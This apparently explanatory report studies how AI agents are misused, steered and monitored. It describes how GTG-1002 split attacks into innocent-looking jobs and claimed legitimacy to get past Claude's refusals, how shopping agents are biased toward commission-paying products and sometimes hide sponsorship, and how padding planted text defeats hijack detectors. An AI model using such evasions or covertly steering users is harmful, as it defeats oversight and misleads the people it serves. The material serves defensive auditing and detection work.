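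The provider may be the only other party able to notice the misuse. It doesn't know who is allowed to approve a payment at the accounts assistant's firm, but it can compare activity across many accounts. Anthropic found an app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used over 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. It had told these people that its service was fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

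Other users divided their work among accounts or sessions to hide its purpose. An Iranian user developed surveillance malware through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations, dividing the work into web programming tasks that looked harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but was less consistent with the harmless-looking tasks. A group in Yemen developed missile guidance software over many sessions so that no single session showed the full aim. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

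### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how a provider detected such a user. GTG-1002 is the company's name for a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The campaign combined false authority with splitting:

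1. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.
2. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate in isolation.
3. The agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, they worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next stage.
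4. The software kept track of the whole attack, so the operators could resume it days later.

The false story worked for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, which it attributes to the "sustained nature of the attack". The investigators also found thousands of requests at peak times, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The agents took in far more data than they produced as text, which suggests they were analysing stolen material rather than explaining it to a human reader.

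Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for signs of misuse, and began working on earlier detection. The account of the campaign gives no starting date, so it's unclear how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

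What a customer's agents do together is a better sign of misuse than high speed alone, since many honest customers also run agents day and night. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

Detection can also begin with a single request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application named civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month and informed other AI companies and the authorities.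 The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

The case also shows how much a provider can miss. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, so the provider didn't keep the content of the conversations. Other attackers used stolen keys, so their activity appeared under the names of innocent customers. One group used a victim's key for about three weeks. A provider that simply bans the account behind suspicious traffic may punish the victim. Some leads have to come from outside the provider's own tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside those tools, and the investigation of the Central African operation began with a tip from outside researchers. Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable, so they don't show how much misuse its methods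 miss.

### Does this amount to surveillance?

These triggers require a record of what each person asks an agent for, what the agent refuses and how the person tries again. An employee may use the same assistant to pay invoices and to draft a complaint about her manager. If the manager can read the record, employees have good reason to stop asking the assistant anything sensitive. One employer, the Central African operation, went as far as scoring its staff's work partly on political grounds and having Claude recommend whom to dismiss.

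Monitoring by providers affects many more people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search may have been justified, but it meant that a company examined the unpublished work of scientists, most of whom had done nothing suspicious.

Some people, however, can't protect themselves from misuse. The users of the dating apps couldn't see the studio's instructions, and the studio wasn't going to report itself. Anthropic argues that safe access to its most capable models in biology requires some data retention and checks on who the users are. The virus case supports this, since the platform's users kept reaching Claude after the bans through services that retained no data. But a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want zero retention. Checking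 customers' identities and institutions in advance could reduce the need to read their conversations, although it would exclude people who can't or don't want to identify themselves.

Within a firm, the objection is stronger against reading conversations than against monitoring actions. The triggers for shared agents, second agents and split payments can mostly use the requester's name, the record, the operation and the amount. Only the trigger for false claims needs the wording of requests, and software can check a claimed approval without showing anyone the text. The firm can keep the conversations in its second log store until an alert gives a reviewer a reason to open it.

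The firm should also tell employees which triggers it uses, apply them to managers as well, and keep the logs out of performance reviews. Anyone who causes an alert should get to explain it before the firm acts against them, because each of the four patterns can have an innocent explanation. Anthropic similarly withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in its biological cases. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and naming them could have put them in danger.

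## Check an intermediary that earns more from some choices

When a manager misuses the accounts assistant, her name is on the request in the log. But the log doesn't show who is responsible when the assistant's provider profits from a choice, because the request itself is legitimate. At the invented firm, for example, the provider had made cards the default and earned a fee on a €1,900 card payment that nobody at the firm had asked for.

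Suppose the firm also lets the assistant order office equipment, and a printer manufacturer pays the provider a commission on each sale. The assistant must choose between printer A, which is worth more to the firm, and printer B, which earns the provider a commission.

### When steering pays

Let d be the firm's loss in euros if it gets printer B instead of printer A, taking price and quality together. The provider earns a commission c on B and nothing on A. If the assistant picks B, there is a probability q that the firm notices and cancels its subscription. The provider then loses V, the profit it expected from the firm in later years. Steering pays when

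c > qV.

If the commission is €30 and future profits from the firm are €600, the provider gains from steering as long as the chance of losing the firm is below 5 per cent. The expected loss is €12 at a 2 per cent chance and €60 at 10 per cent.

The firm is more likely to notice a large loss than a small one. Suppose each euro of loss adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the firm leaves, so q = 0.001d. The provider's expected cost is then 0.6d, so steering the firm to earn €30 is profitable whenever the firm's loss is below €50. The provider would avoid the worst swaps because the firm is more likely to notice them, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to detect steering.

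The risk of losing a customer is a weak check on biased choices when the customer would bring little future business, such as a traveller who uses a booking agent once. It is also weak when leaving is inconvenient. A firm that has connected its mailbox, bank and supplier register to an assistant may keep using it even after noticing the bias.

Economists studied this conflict before AI agents existed. Hagiu and Jullien (2011), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, identify two reasons an intermediary might make customers search more than they would like. It may accept fewer visitors in return for more revenue per visit, much like the provider's trade-off between commissions and customers. It may also want to influence stores' decisions, such as their prices.

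Experiments can partly show how often customers notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with one of five AI models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards the team asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column gives the share of the books participants named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

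| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

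Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the model was trying to persuade them without a label. Noticing bias also doesn't always lead people to leave. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and when they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. We can't estimate q for a firm's software contract from a cheap book chosen in one session, but the results give little reason to expect customers to guard against steering on their own.

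### Why permission checks miss it

Printer B costs €380, the seller is on the approved list, and the assistant may place orders, so the monitor finds that the purchase meets all six conditions of the grant. A budget wouldn't catch the steering, because the firm would have spent about as much on printer A. The purchase also passes a check against the exact wording of the task, since "order a printer for the second floor" leaves the choice to the assistant. The evidence of steering comes from comparing printer B with printer A, which the purchase order doesn't mention.

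A better option can be missing from the candidates before the agent compares them. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated shopping sessions based on Amazon reviews, each with a product that the real customer had bought and rated highly. That product was among the candidates in about a fifth of sessions when the simulated user first committed to one platform, and in nearly nine tenths when an agent asked every platform.

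The order of the list matters too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows and shuffled them between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. These models are now old, and one update reversed Gemini's bias towards the bottom row, so a firm would have to test the model it uses. But the experiment shows that a provider can steer an agent by sorting a list, without instructing it to favour a product.

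An assistant can steer a buyer even by asking a question. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the rival is better on another feature, and they have equal battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A buyer who cares most about the rival's strong feature can honestly answer "comfort", and so can a buyer who cares most about comfort. Both get the sponsored pair, although it is the better choice only for the second buyer. The two conversations are identical, so an auditor who reads only the transcript can't tell which buyer got the wrong pair.

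For each purchase, the record should therefore include:

- the request, and every question the agent asked before choosing;
- all the options the search returned, with their prices, positions and labels, including any that a filter removed and the rule that removed them;
- the ranking the agent received and the options it showed the user;
- the defaults that applied, and who set them;
- the commission on each option at that moment, and where each link really led;
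- the versions of the model and its instructions.

The firm can record the conversation and the final order itself. Most of the other records are on the provider's servers, so the firm has to ask for them in the contract. The commission data matters most, because without it nobody knows which product to check.

### A paired audit

Even a complete record shows only what the assistant chose with the commission in place. Somebody also has to find out what it would have chosen otherwise. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as this difference:

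P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the situation. The symbol do(π) means that somebody introduces the commercial intervention π, and do(∅) means that nobody does. The formula is the probability that the agent picks the promoted product when there is a commission, minus the probability that it picks the same product when there is none.

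A paired audit estimates this by running each request twice:

1. The auditor draws a sample of real requests and saves the catalogue, prices and customer information that applied to each.
2. The assistant handles each request once with the commission on and once with it off, in random order and in separate sessions, and stops before paying.
3. The auditor notes whether the assistant chose the commission-paying product each time.
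4. The auditor counts the pairs in which the choice changed, in each direction.

In an invented audit of 400 requests, the results might look like this:

| | Commission off: paying product | Commission off: another product |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission on: paying product** | 116 | 60 |
| **Commission on: another product** | 24 | 200 |

The commission raises the paying product's share from 35 to 44 per cent (from 140 to 176 of 400 choices). The choice switches to the paying product in 60 pairs and away from it in 24.

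The 24 switches away are a reminder that a language model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. If the commission had no effect, chance would produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

(60 − 24)² / (60 + 24) = 36² / 84 ≈ 15.4.

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and a value of 15.4 less than once in ten thousand. The 316 pairs that didn't change affect the size of the shift but not the statistic. The shift's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 13.4 points. No single pair proves steering, so the audit can't identify which customers were misled because of the commission.

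The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If a few customers made most of the 400 requests, the auditor should compare results by customer, or the result will look more certain than it is. A statistically clear shift doesn't establish harm. The auditor needs to estimate d for the pairs that changed, because a 9-point shift between two equally good printers wouldn't harm the firm.

Turning the commission off completely is the hard part. Deleting a line about the sponsor from the assistant's instructions is enough only if the commission doesn't influence the choice in any other way. It may also have affected the search filter, the default settings or the model's training data. A model trained to earn more revenue would pick printer B in both runs, so the audit would find no difference. In that case, the "off" run would need a version of the model trained without the revenue data.

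Li ran a small test of this kind on 40 invented shopping cases. One model asked the customer a question, and a second recommended a product without being told which one had a sponsor. The recommender picked the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases after a neutral question, and also when the questioning model was told that the platform would profit but instructed to remain helpful. The figure rose to 70 per cent when the questioning model was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. That change harmed the simulated customer in 12 cases and helped in none. A language-model judge rated all 20 recommendations it checked from this last group as consistent with the conversation, but flagged the questions as one-sided when it scored them separately. The cases share one simple template, so the percentages are weak evidence about real shops. But the test does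 show that an incentive doesn't always change a model's choices, which is a reason to measure its effect before accusing a provider.

### Who can run the audit, and what outsiders can do

Either the provider or an auditor with access to a test copy of the provider's system can run a paired audit. The invented firm is both principal and operator, so it can demand this access before it signs a contract. A traveller who uses a booking site's agent has no such bargaining power, and the site may share in the commission, so a regulator or consumer organisation would have to require the audit. The auditor should choose the requests and verify that the test copy is the version customers use, because a provider that knows the test cases can make its system pass them.

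Outsiders who can't switch off a commission can still experiment with what the agent sees. Allouah and colleagues randomly assigned labels to products in their mock shop. A "Sponsored" label reduced the chance of selection from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 7.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label, which signals the platform's own endorsement, raised it to 24.3, 19.9 and 42.6 per cent respectively. A shop that earns more from one product would therefore do better to endorse it than to label it honestly as an advertisement.

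These shopping agents had instructions to work for the buyer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Wadi and Ma in which the penalty for sponsored items weakened when the instructions named a booking platform as the agent's principal. A model may therefore look more resistant to sponsorship in a mock shop with neutral instructions than it is inside a vendor's product.

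The firm can also give the same request to an independent agent, or have an employee look for a better printer. A single difference may have an innocent cause, such as a delivery time that only one agent knew. If the differences favour commission-paying products month after month, the firm has good grounds to ask for the full audit. It can also check whether the assistant's purchases change when a commission starts or ends, provided that prices and products stayed the same.

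Users can partly defend themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that such a prompt, about thirty tokens long, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table makes it harder for the model to leave out the rival's advantages, but it can't include a printer that the provider's filter removed before the model saw the list.

### Advertisements aimed at the agent

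A manufacturer can also try to influence the assistant without paying its provider. In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, an AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to shopping agents. The rewrites raised the product's share of choices by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

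Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested advertisements written for agents. They asked models from four companies to rank seven listings at a time and recorded how often the advertised listing reached the top two. The listings came from real beauty products, food supplements, job postings and rental homes. In the condition closest to real use, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models often ranked the advertised listing no higher than before, or lower. Within each company's range, the stronger model was more likely to do the extra research that the effect depended on, so buying a more capable model isn't a reliable defence. The team supplied the research results itself, so it didn't test whether a live search engine would have returned them.

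The advertisements followed the rules that platforms already enforce, such as bans on false claims and on disparaging competitors. These rules are based on long experience of what deceives human readers, and Davidson and colleagues point out that nobody knows as much about what deceives agents. The advertisements also contained no instructions to the agent, so defences against hijacking through planted text had nothing to detect.

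To detect this kind of steering, the auditor would have to keep the provider's commission fixed and run each request with and without the seller's advertisement. Turning the commission on and off wouldn't reveal the steering, because the advertisement would be present in both runs.

Paid content is still rare in the tools that agents use. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and found signs of advertising on 579, or 0.57 per cent. Servers that require a login could have more. The team collected 6,499 advertisements, of which only 9.3 per cent were explicitly labelled. Nearly two thirds of the links concealed their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server's own address. In those cases, the company running the server collects the commission and also controls the evidence of where the link leads.

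### Disclosure and the duty of loyalty

The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertising disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires advertisements to be labelled as such, with a statement of on whose behalf they appear and why the user sees them. Pouryousef and colleagues note that these rules rest on the assumption that the user sees the label next to the advertisement. When an advertisement arrives in a tool's result, the model receives the label as ordinary text and may leave it out of its answer. They cite tests in which models told to favour a sponsor hid the sponsorship from the user. They propose attaching a standard set of fields to each paid item, giving the advertiser, the reason for selection, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's own software could then display these fields regardless of what the model wrote.

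This would supply the missing label, but the label may have little effect. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, sponsored choices fell slightly after a warning and labels, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. There is also nothing to label when the provider removes printer A from the list or the assistant asks a slanted question. Qiu and Mei distinguish four tiers of influence: mentioning a product, framing the information, redirecting what the user does, and shaping preferences over time. They find that both existing systems and researchers' proposed mechanisms concentrate on product mentions, the easiest tier to govern. Disclosure would still help auditors, who need to know which options earn the provider more.

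A duty of loyalty would go further by restricting the conflict itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law on people and companies that act for others, describes it in three sections:

- Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.
- Section 8.02 forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions.
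- Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with the principal as an opposing party, or on behalf of one.

The principal can consent to an exception after learning the relevant facts. If the provider owed the firm this duty, an undisclosed commission on printer B would breach section 8.02 even if B were just as good as A. If the provider made printer B itself, section 8.03 would apply too. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which an AI agent buys from the more expensive of two sellers because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has been disloyal even though it has helped the user, who still pays less than the maximum they had set.

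It is hard to establish whom the agent works for. The same paper notes that a shop's assistant that won't discuss a competitor's product is legally the agent of the shop, not of the customer. A provider could write into its terms that the assistant acts for the provider, and ask for consent to all commissions in the same document. A firm that consents this way learns nothing about the printer it is about to buy. A useful duty would therefore need both a rule about which products providers may present as the buyer's representative and access to the evidence from a paired audit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* says that companies may have to put barriers between their services to show that no conflict of interest exists.

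Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, don't think such measures can work within a platform that optimises for its own profit, because a better model only helps the platform pursue that profit more effectively. They want an agent that the user owns and controls. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but somebody still has to supply the model and pay for it, and agents that are free to users would probably need income from sellers.

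### Separate agents for buyers and sellers

A buyer's agent can collect offers from competing platforms, each with its own sales agent that has an incentive to exaggerate. In Hong and colleagues' simulation, a third of the platforms described their products in selectively positive terms. These platforms took 73 to 78 per cent of the top positions when the buyer's agent judged each offer without using past results. Their share fell to 36 to 41 per cent when the agent kept a record of how accurate each platform's earlier claims had proved after a purchase.

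Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, analyse such a record mathematically. The buyer's agent ranks each offer by

score = A − ω,

where A is the relevance that the platform claims, between 0 and 1, and ω is a correction for past exaggeration. After a purchase, the agent learns the true value r and updates the correction for that platform:

new ω = ω + η(A − r − ω).

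η determines how fast the agent learns. Suppose η is 0.5, and a platform claims 0.9 for a product that turns out to be worth 0.6. The correction rises from 0 to 0.15, so the agent scores the platform's next claim of 0.9 as 0.75. If the platform exaggerates by the same amount again, the correction rises to 0.225.

Without correction, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim the maximum. The claims then carry no information, and the agent chooses at random. With the correction, buyers can end up better off than on their original platform, but only after enough purchases. The agent learns about a platform only by buying from it, so the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a test based on Amazon data, buyers on average still did worse than if they had stayed on their original platform. The method would suit the invented firm's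 weekly stationery orders better than its printers, which it replaces every few years.

There is a reasonable case for openly commercial agents in such a market. A manufacturer's own agent has information on stock, discounts and delivery dates, and the firm using it knows that it represents the manufacturer. Commissions can also pay for advice that a small firm couldn't otherwise afford. Qiu and Mei accept that people short of time may benefit when a system shows them relevant products. In Salvi and colleagues' study, people who used the chat were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, even though the chats promoted sponsored books.

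*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that general assistants are right to be reluctant to sell and that selling should be left to agents that openly represent merchants. Among 279 old chatbot replies to apparent purchase requests, 63 recommended something and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Tannenbaum then gave a model the same product facts under two sets of instructions. It proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative and in two as a general assistant. In both roles, it chose a product clearly and correctly in three of the five. Some of its offers had no basis in the facts. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors how AI models present its customers' brands, and five scenarios are far too few for firm conclusions. The pilot still suggests that a sales agent needs its own checks for unsuitable sales and invented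 offers.

Even when an intermediary is open about its incentives, the firm still needs its own assistant, since a warning did little to protect the participants in Salvi and colleagues' study. The firm is better off if that assistant compares the offers and sales agents can't influence the ranking.

### When the vendor also runs the alerts

The accounts assistant's provider also sells the firm a dashboard that raises alerts about misuse. The dashboard may work well for planted invoices and split payments, since the provider has no stake in either. But the provider would lose its fee, and perhaps the customer, if the dashboard raised an alert about card fees. The steering model applies again, except that the provider now also influences q, the chance that the firm finds out. It could avoid such alerts without suppressing any, by never building a trigger for its own commissions or by not recording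 the options its filter removed. The provider has the same incentive to overlook faults in the assistant, since every alert about a hijacking or a step outside the task is also evidence against its product.

If the firm moved all monitoring to another company, that company would see much less than the provider, which sees the model's internal steps and can compare activity across many customers, as Anthropic did when it traced the GTG-1002 campaign. The firm can instead leave alerts that depend on this information with the provider and have somebody else check the provider's own conduct. An auditor is a better choice for this if the firm selects and pays it, because an auditor that depends on the provider for its next contract has a similar conflict of interest.

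Some checks are simple enough for the firm to do itself. It can use its bank statements to count the invoices that the assistant paid by card even though the supplier accepted transfers, and add up the fees. It can keep its own copy of the log so that it still has the evidence if it changes providers. It can also test the dashboard by creating a purchase in which the printer that pays commission is clearly the worse choice, and seeing whether an alert arrives. If the dashboard flags a planted invoice but not this purchase, the firm needs to build its own alert for purchases like it.

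## Set alert thresholds when misuse is rare

The triggers for hijackings, drift, misuse by employees and biased purchases all flag some innocent sessions. When misuse is rare, false alerts can far outnumber true ones, even with a detector that did well in tests. Three rates determine the *precision*, which is the share of alerts that point to real misuse. *Prevalence* is the share of all sessions in which misuse takes place. The *detection rate* is the share of those sessions that raise an alert, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent sessions that raise one.

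### Fifteen true alerts and 188 false ones

Suppose the accounts assistant runs 1,000 sessions and outsiders hijack 20 of them, a prevalence of 2 per cent. The firm's detector has a detection rate of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured these rates for a simple statistical model that counts which tools an agent calls and adds features such as session length.

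| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent | 188 | 792 | 980 |
| Total | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

Before rounding, 15.4 of 203.6 alerts are true, which is a precision of 0.076. A reviewer opens about twelve false alerts for every true one. With prevalence π, detection rate t and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

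If outsiders hijack only one session in a thousand, the same detector raises 192 false alerts for every 0.77 true ones. Precision falls to 0.004, so a reviewer has to open about 250 alerts to find one hijack.

When 2 per cent of sessions are hijacked, an alert raises the probability of a hijack to 7.6 per cent, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 0.6 per cent. Catching more hijacks would hardly improve the precision, which is the share of alerts that are true. A detector that caught all 20 hijacks and still flagged 188 innocent sessions would have a precision of 9.6 per cent. For half of the alerts to be true at the present detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.2 to 1.6 per cent.

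This problem is older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 innocent records. Axelsson wrote that nobody had studied how people respond to false alarms in computer security, but research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

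A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence at which it was measured. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors meant to catch coding agents going wrong. At a prevalence of 8.1 per cent, a language-model judge detected 95.4 per cent of the bad runs and flagged 5.6 per cent of the good ones, giving a precision of about 0.60. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, the same rates would give a precision of only 0.26. A monitor based on fixed patterns detected 86 per cent of the bad runs but also flagged 78 per cent of the good ones, so its precision was only 0.089 at 8.1 per cent prevalence.

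### Why an AUROC of 0.879 hides this

The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.879, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC compares one hijacked session with one innocent session at a time, so a score of 0.879 means that, on average, 12.1 per cent of innocent sessions score higher than a hijacked one. The firm has 980 innocent sessions, so that is about 119 of them. In a balanced test with 20 hijacked and 20 innocent sessions, it would be only two or three. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

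Most published tests are closer to the balanced case. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors, including those of TrajAD, LlamaFirewall and Zavrak's detector. Where a test set contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of it. None of the evaluations varied this share, which can greatly affect precision. TrajAD's precision would fall from 82.9 to about 9 per cent if 2 per cent of runs were faulty instead of half and its error rates stayed the same. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. Six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

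Abbasi and colleagues used two collections of agent sessions for their own tests. The first comes from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), for which a language model wrote 12,536 records of agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. These include 5,536 successful hijacks, 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 sessions in which the agent resists a planted instruction, and 1,500 innocent sessions that resemble attacks. The second collection consists of recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Meta tested LlamaFirewall, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 innocent ones.

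The team set each threshold on training data, at the level that caught 80 per cent of the training attacks, and didn't adjust it afterwards. These are the results on AgentDrift, with precision and alerts calculated for a prevalence of 2 per cent:

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
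| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| The full text of every step | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |

Using the order of calls instead of tool counts raises the AUROC by only 0.057 but triples the precision, because the false-positive rate falls by three quarters. The detector in the last row failed on AgentDojo, so its results here don't make it a solution.

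### Innocent sessions that look like attacks

The false-positive rate of 0.192 is an average over easy and difficult sessions. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector trained on AgentDrift, gives two examples of difficult sessions: an email with a genuine security warning, and a message to an audit address that belongs to the user's organisation. At the invented firm, a letter from a supplier that really has changed banks would be another example.

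The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary innocent sessions and 38.7 per cent of difficult ones. At 2 per cent prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if every innocent session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were difficult. The precision of 0.076 comes from a test whose designers chose to make 27 per cent of the innocent sessions difficult. A firm whose suppliers often change their details could get considerably lower precision.

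A detector can also catch some kinds of hijack far more often than others, which its overall detection rate doesn't show. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own simple detector caught 88.0 per cent of the hijacks in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions to the end. It caught 23.1 per cent of those in which the agent acted on the planted instruction only several steps later, and 8.2 per cent of those in which the agent complied for a step or two and then returned to its task. The case of invoice 2207 resembles the last kind, since the assistant makes one wrong payment and then carries on with the day's invoices.

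### New tools and a new benchmark

A firm's agents get new tools over time. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the trained detectors. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the detector that reads the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while that of the detector that reads only behaviour stayed at 0.830. The behaviour-only detector became the better of the two when roughly half of the tool calls still used familiar tools. The share of innocent sessions that raised an alert rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent, so a firm that connected its assistant to a set of new services could overwhelm its reviewers with false alerts.

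The main cause was that the detector had a code for "unknown tool" but had never seen it during training, and the untrained code happened to push scores towards "attack". When the team replaced a fifth of the tool names with this code during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent even as the names disappeared. Thresholds can also fail for other reasons. A detector that reads the text of each step doesn't have this gap, but it missed about two thirds of the hijacks in banking when its training had included no banking sessions.

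An attacker can also exploit what a detector has learned. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to contain shorter tool outputs, probably because of how the model wrote them. An attacker can make these outputs longer by adding to the planted text. Adding 1,200 characters reduced the tool-count detector's detection rate from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent, and the call-order detector's to zero. The test covered only the detectors' scores, not whether the longer text would still have hijacked an agent.

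Every detector trained on AgentDrift failed on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The tool-count detector flagged 22.4 per cent of innocent sessions and 22.5 per cent of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so hijacking in AgentDojo can be detected.

On AgentDrift, the full-text detector's strongest evidence that a session was ordinary was the number "2026", which appeared in 74.2 per cent of ordinary training sessions and 4.6 per cent of hijacked ones. The detector had learned how the benchmark's records were generated. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, because five fixed phrases used by the attacks appear in 99.6 per cent of the hijacked sessions and in no ordinary ones. A high score on either benchmark may be weak evidence that a detector can recognise a hijacked agent.

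### AlignmentCheck with two models

AlignmentCheck, the language-model judge from LlamaFirewall, wasn't trained on either benchmark, and its performance did generalise. Abbasi and colleagues ran its published prompt with two models, showing them the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs. On AgentDojo, the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models' alerts differed much more than their AUROCs. The table uses the judge's own decision rule, which raises an alert if any step is suspicious, and again assumes 2 per cent prevalence.

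| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, detection rate | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| AgentDojo, false-positive rate | 0.173 | 0.038 |
| AgentDojo, precision | 0.096 | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift, detection rate | 0.847 | 0.874 |
| AgentDrift, false-positive rate | 0.221 | 0.313 |
| AgentDrift, precision | 0.073 | 0.054 |

With Claude, about one alert in three (0.320) would be real on AgentDojo and one in nineteen on AgentDrift. Llama did slightly better than Claude on AgentDrift, but a Llama model also wrote those records, so they may have been familiar to it. The AgentDojo figure is also uncertain. It depends on about 15 false alerts among 392 innocent sessions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of those false alerts occurred because Claude refused to answer, which the software counts as a sign of danger.

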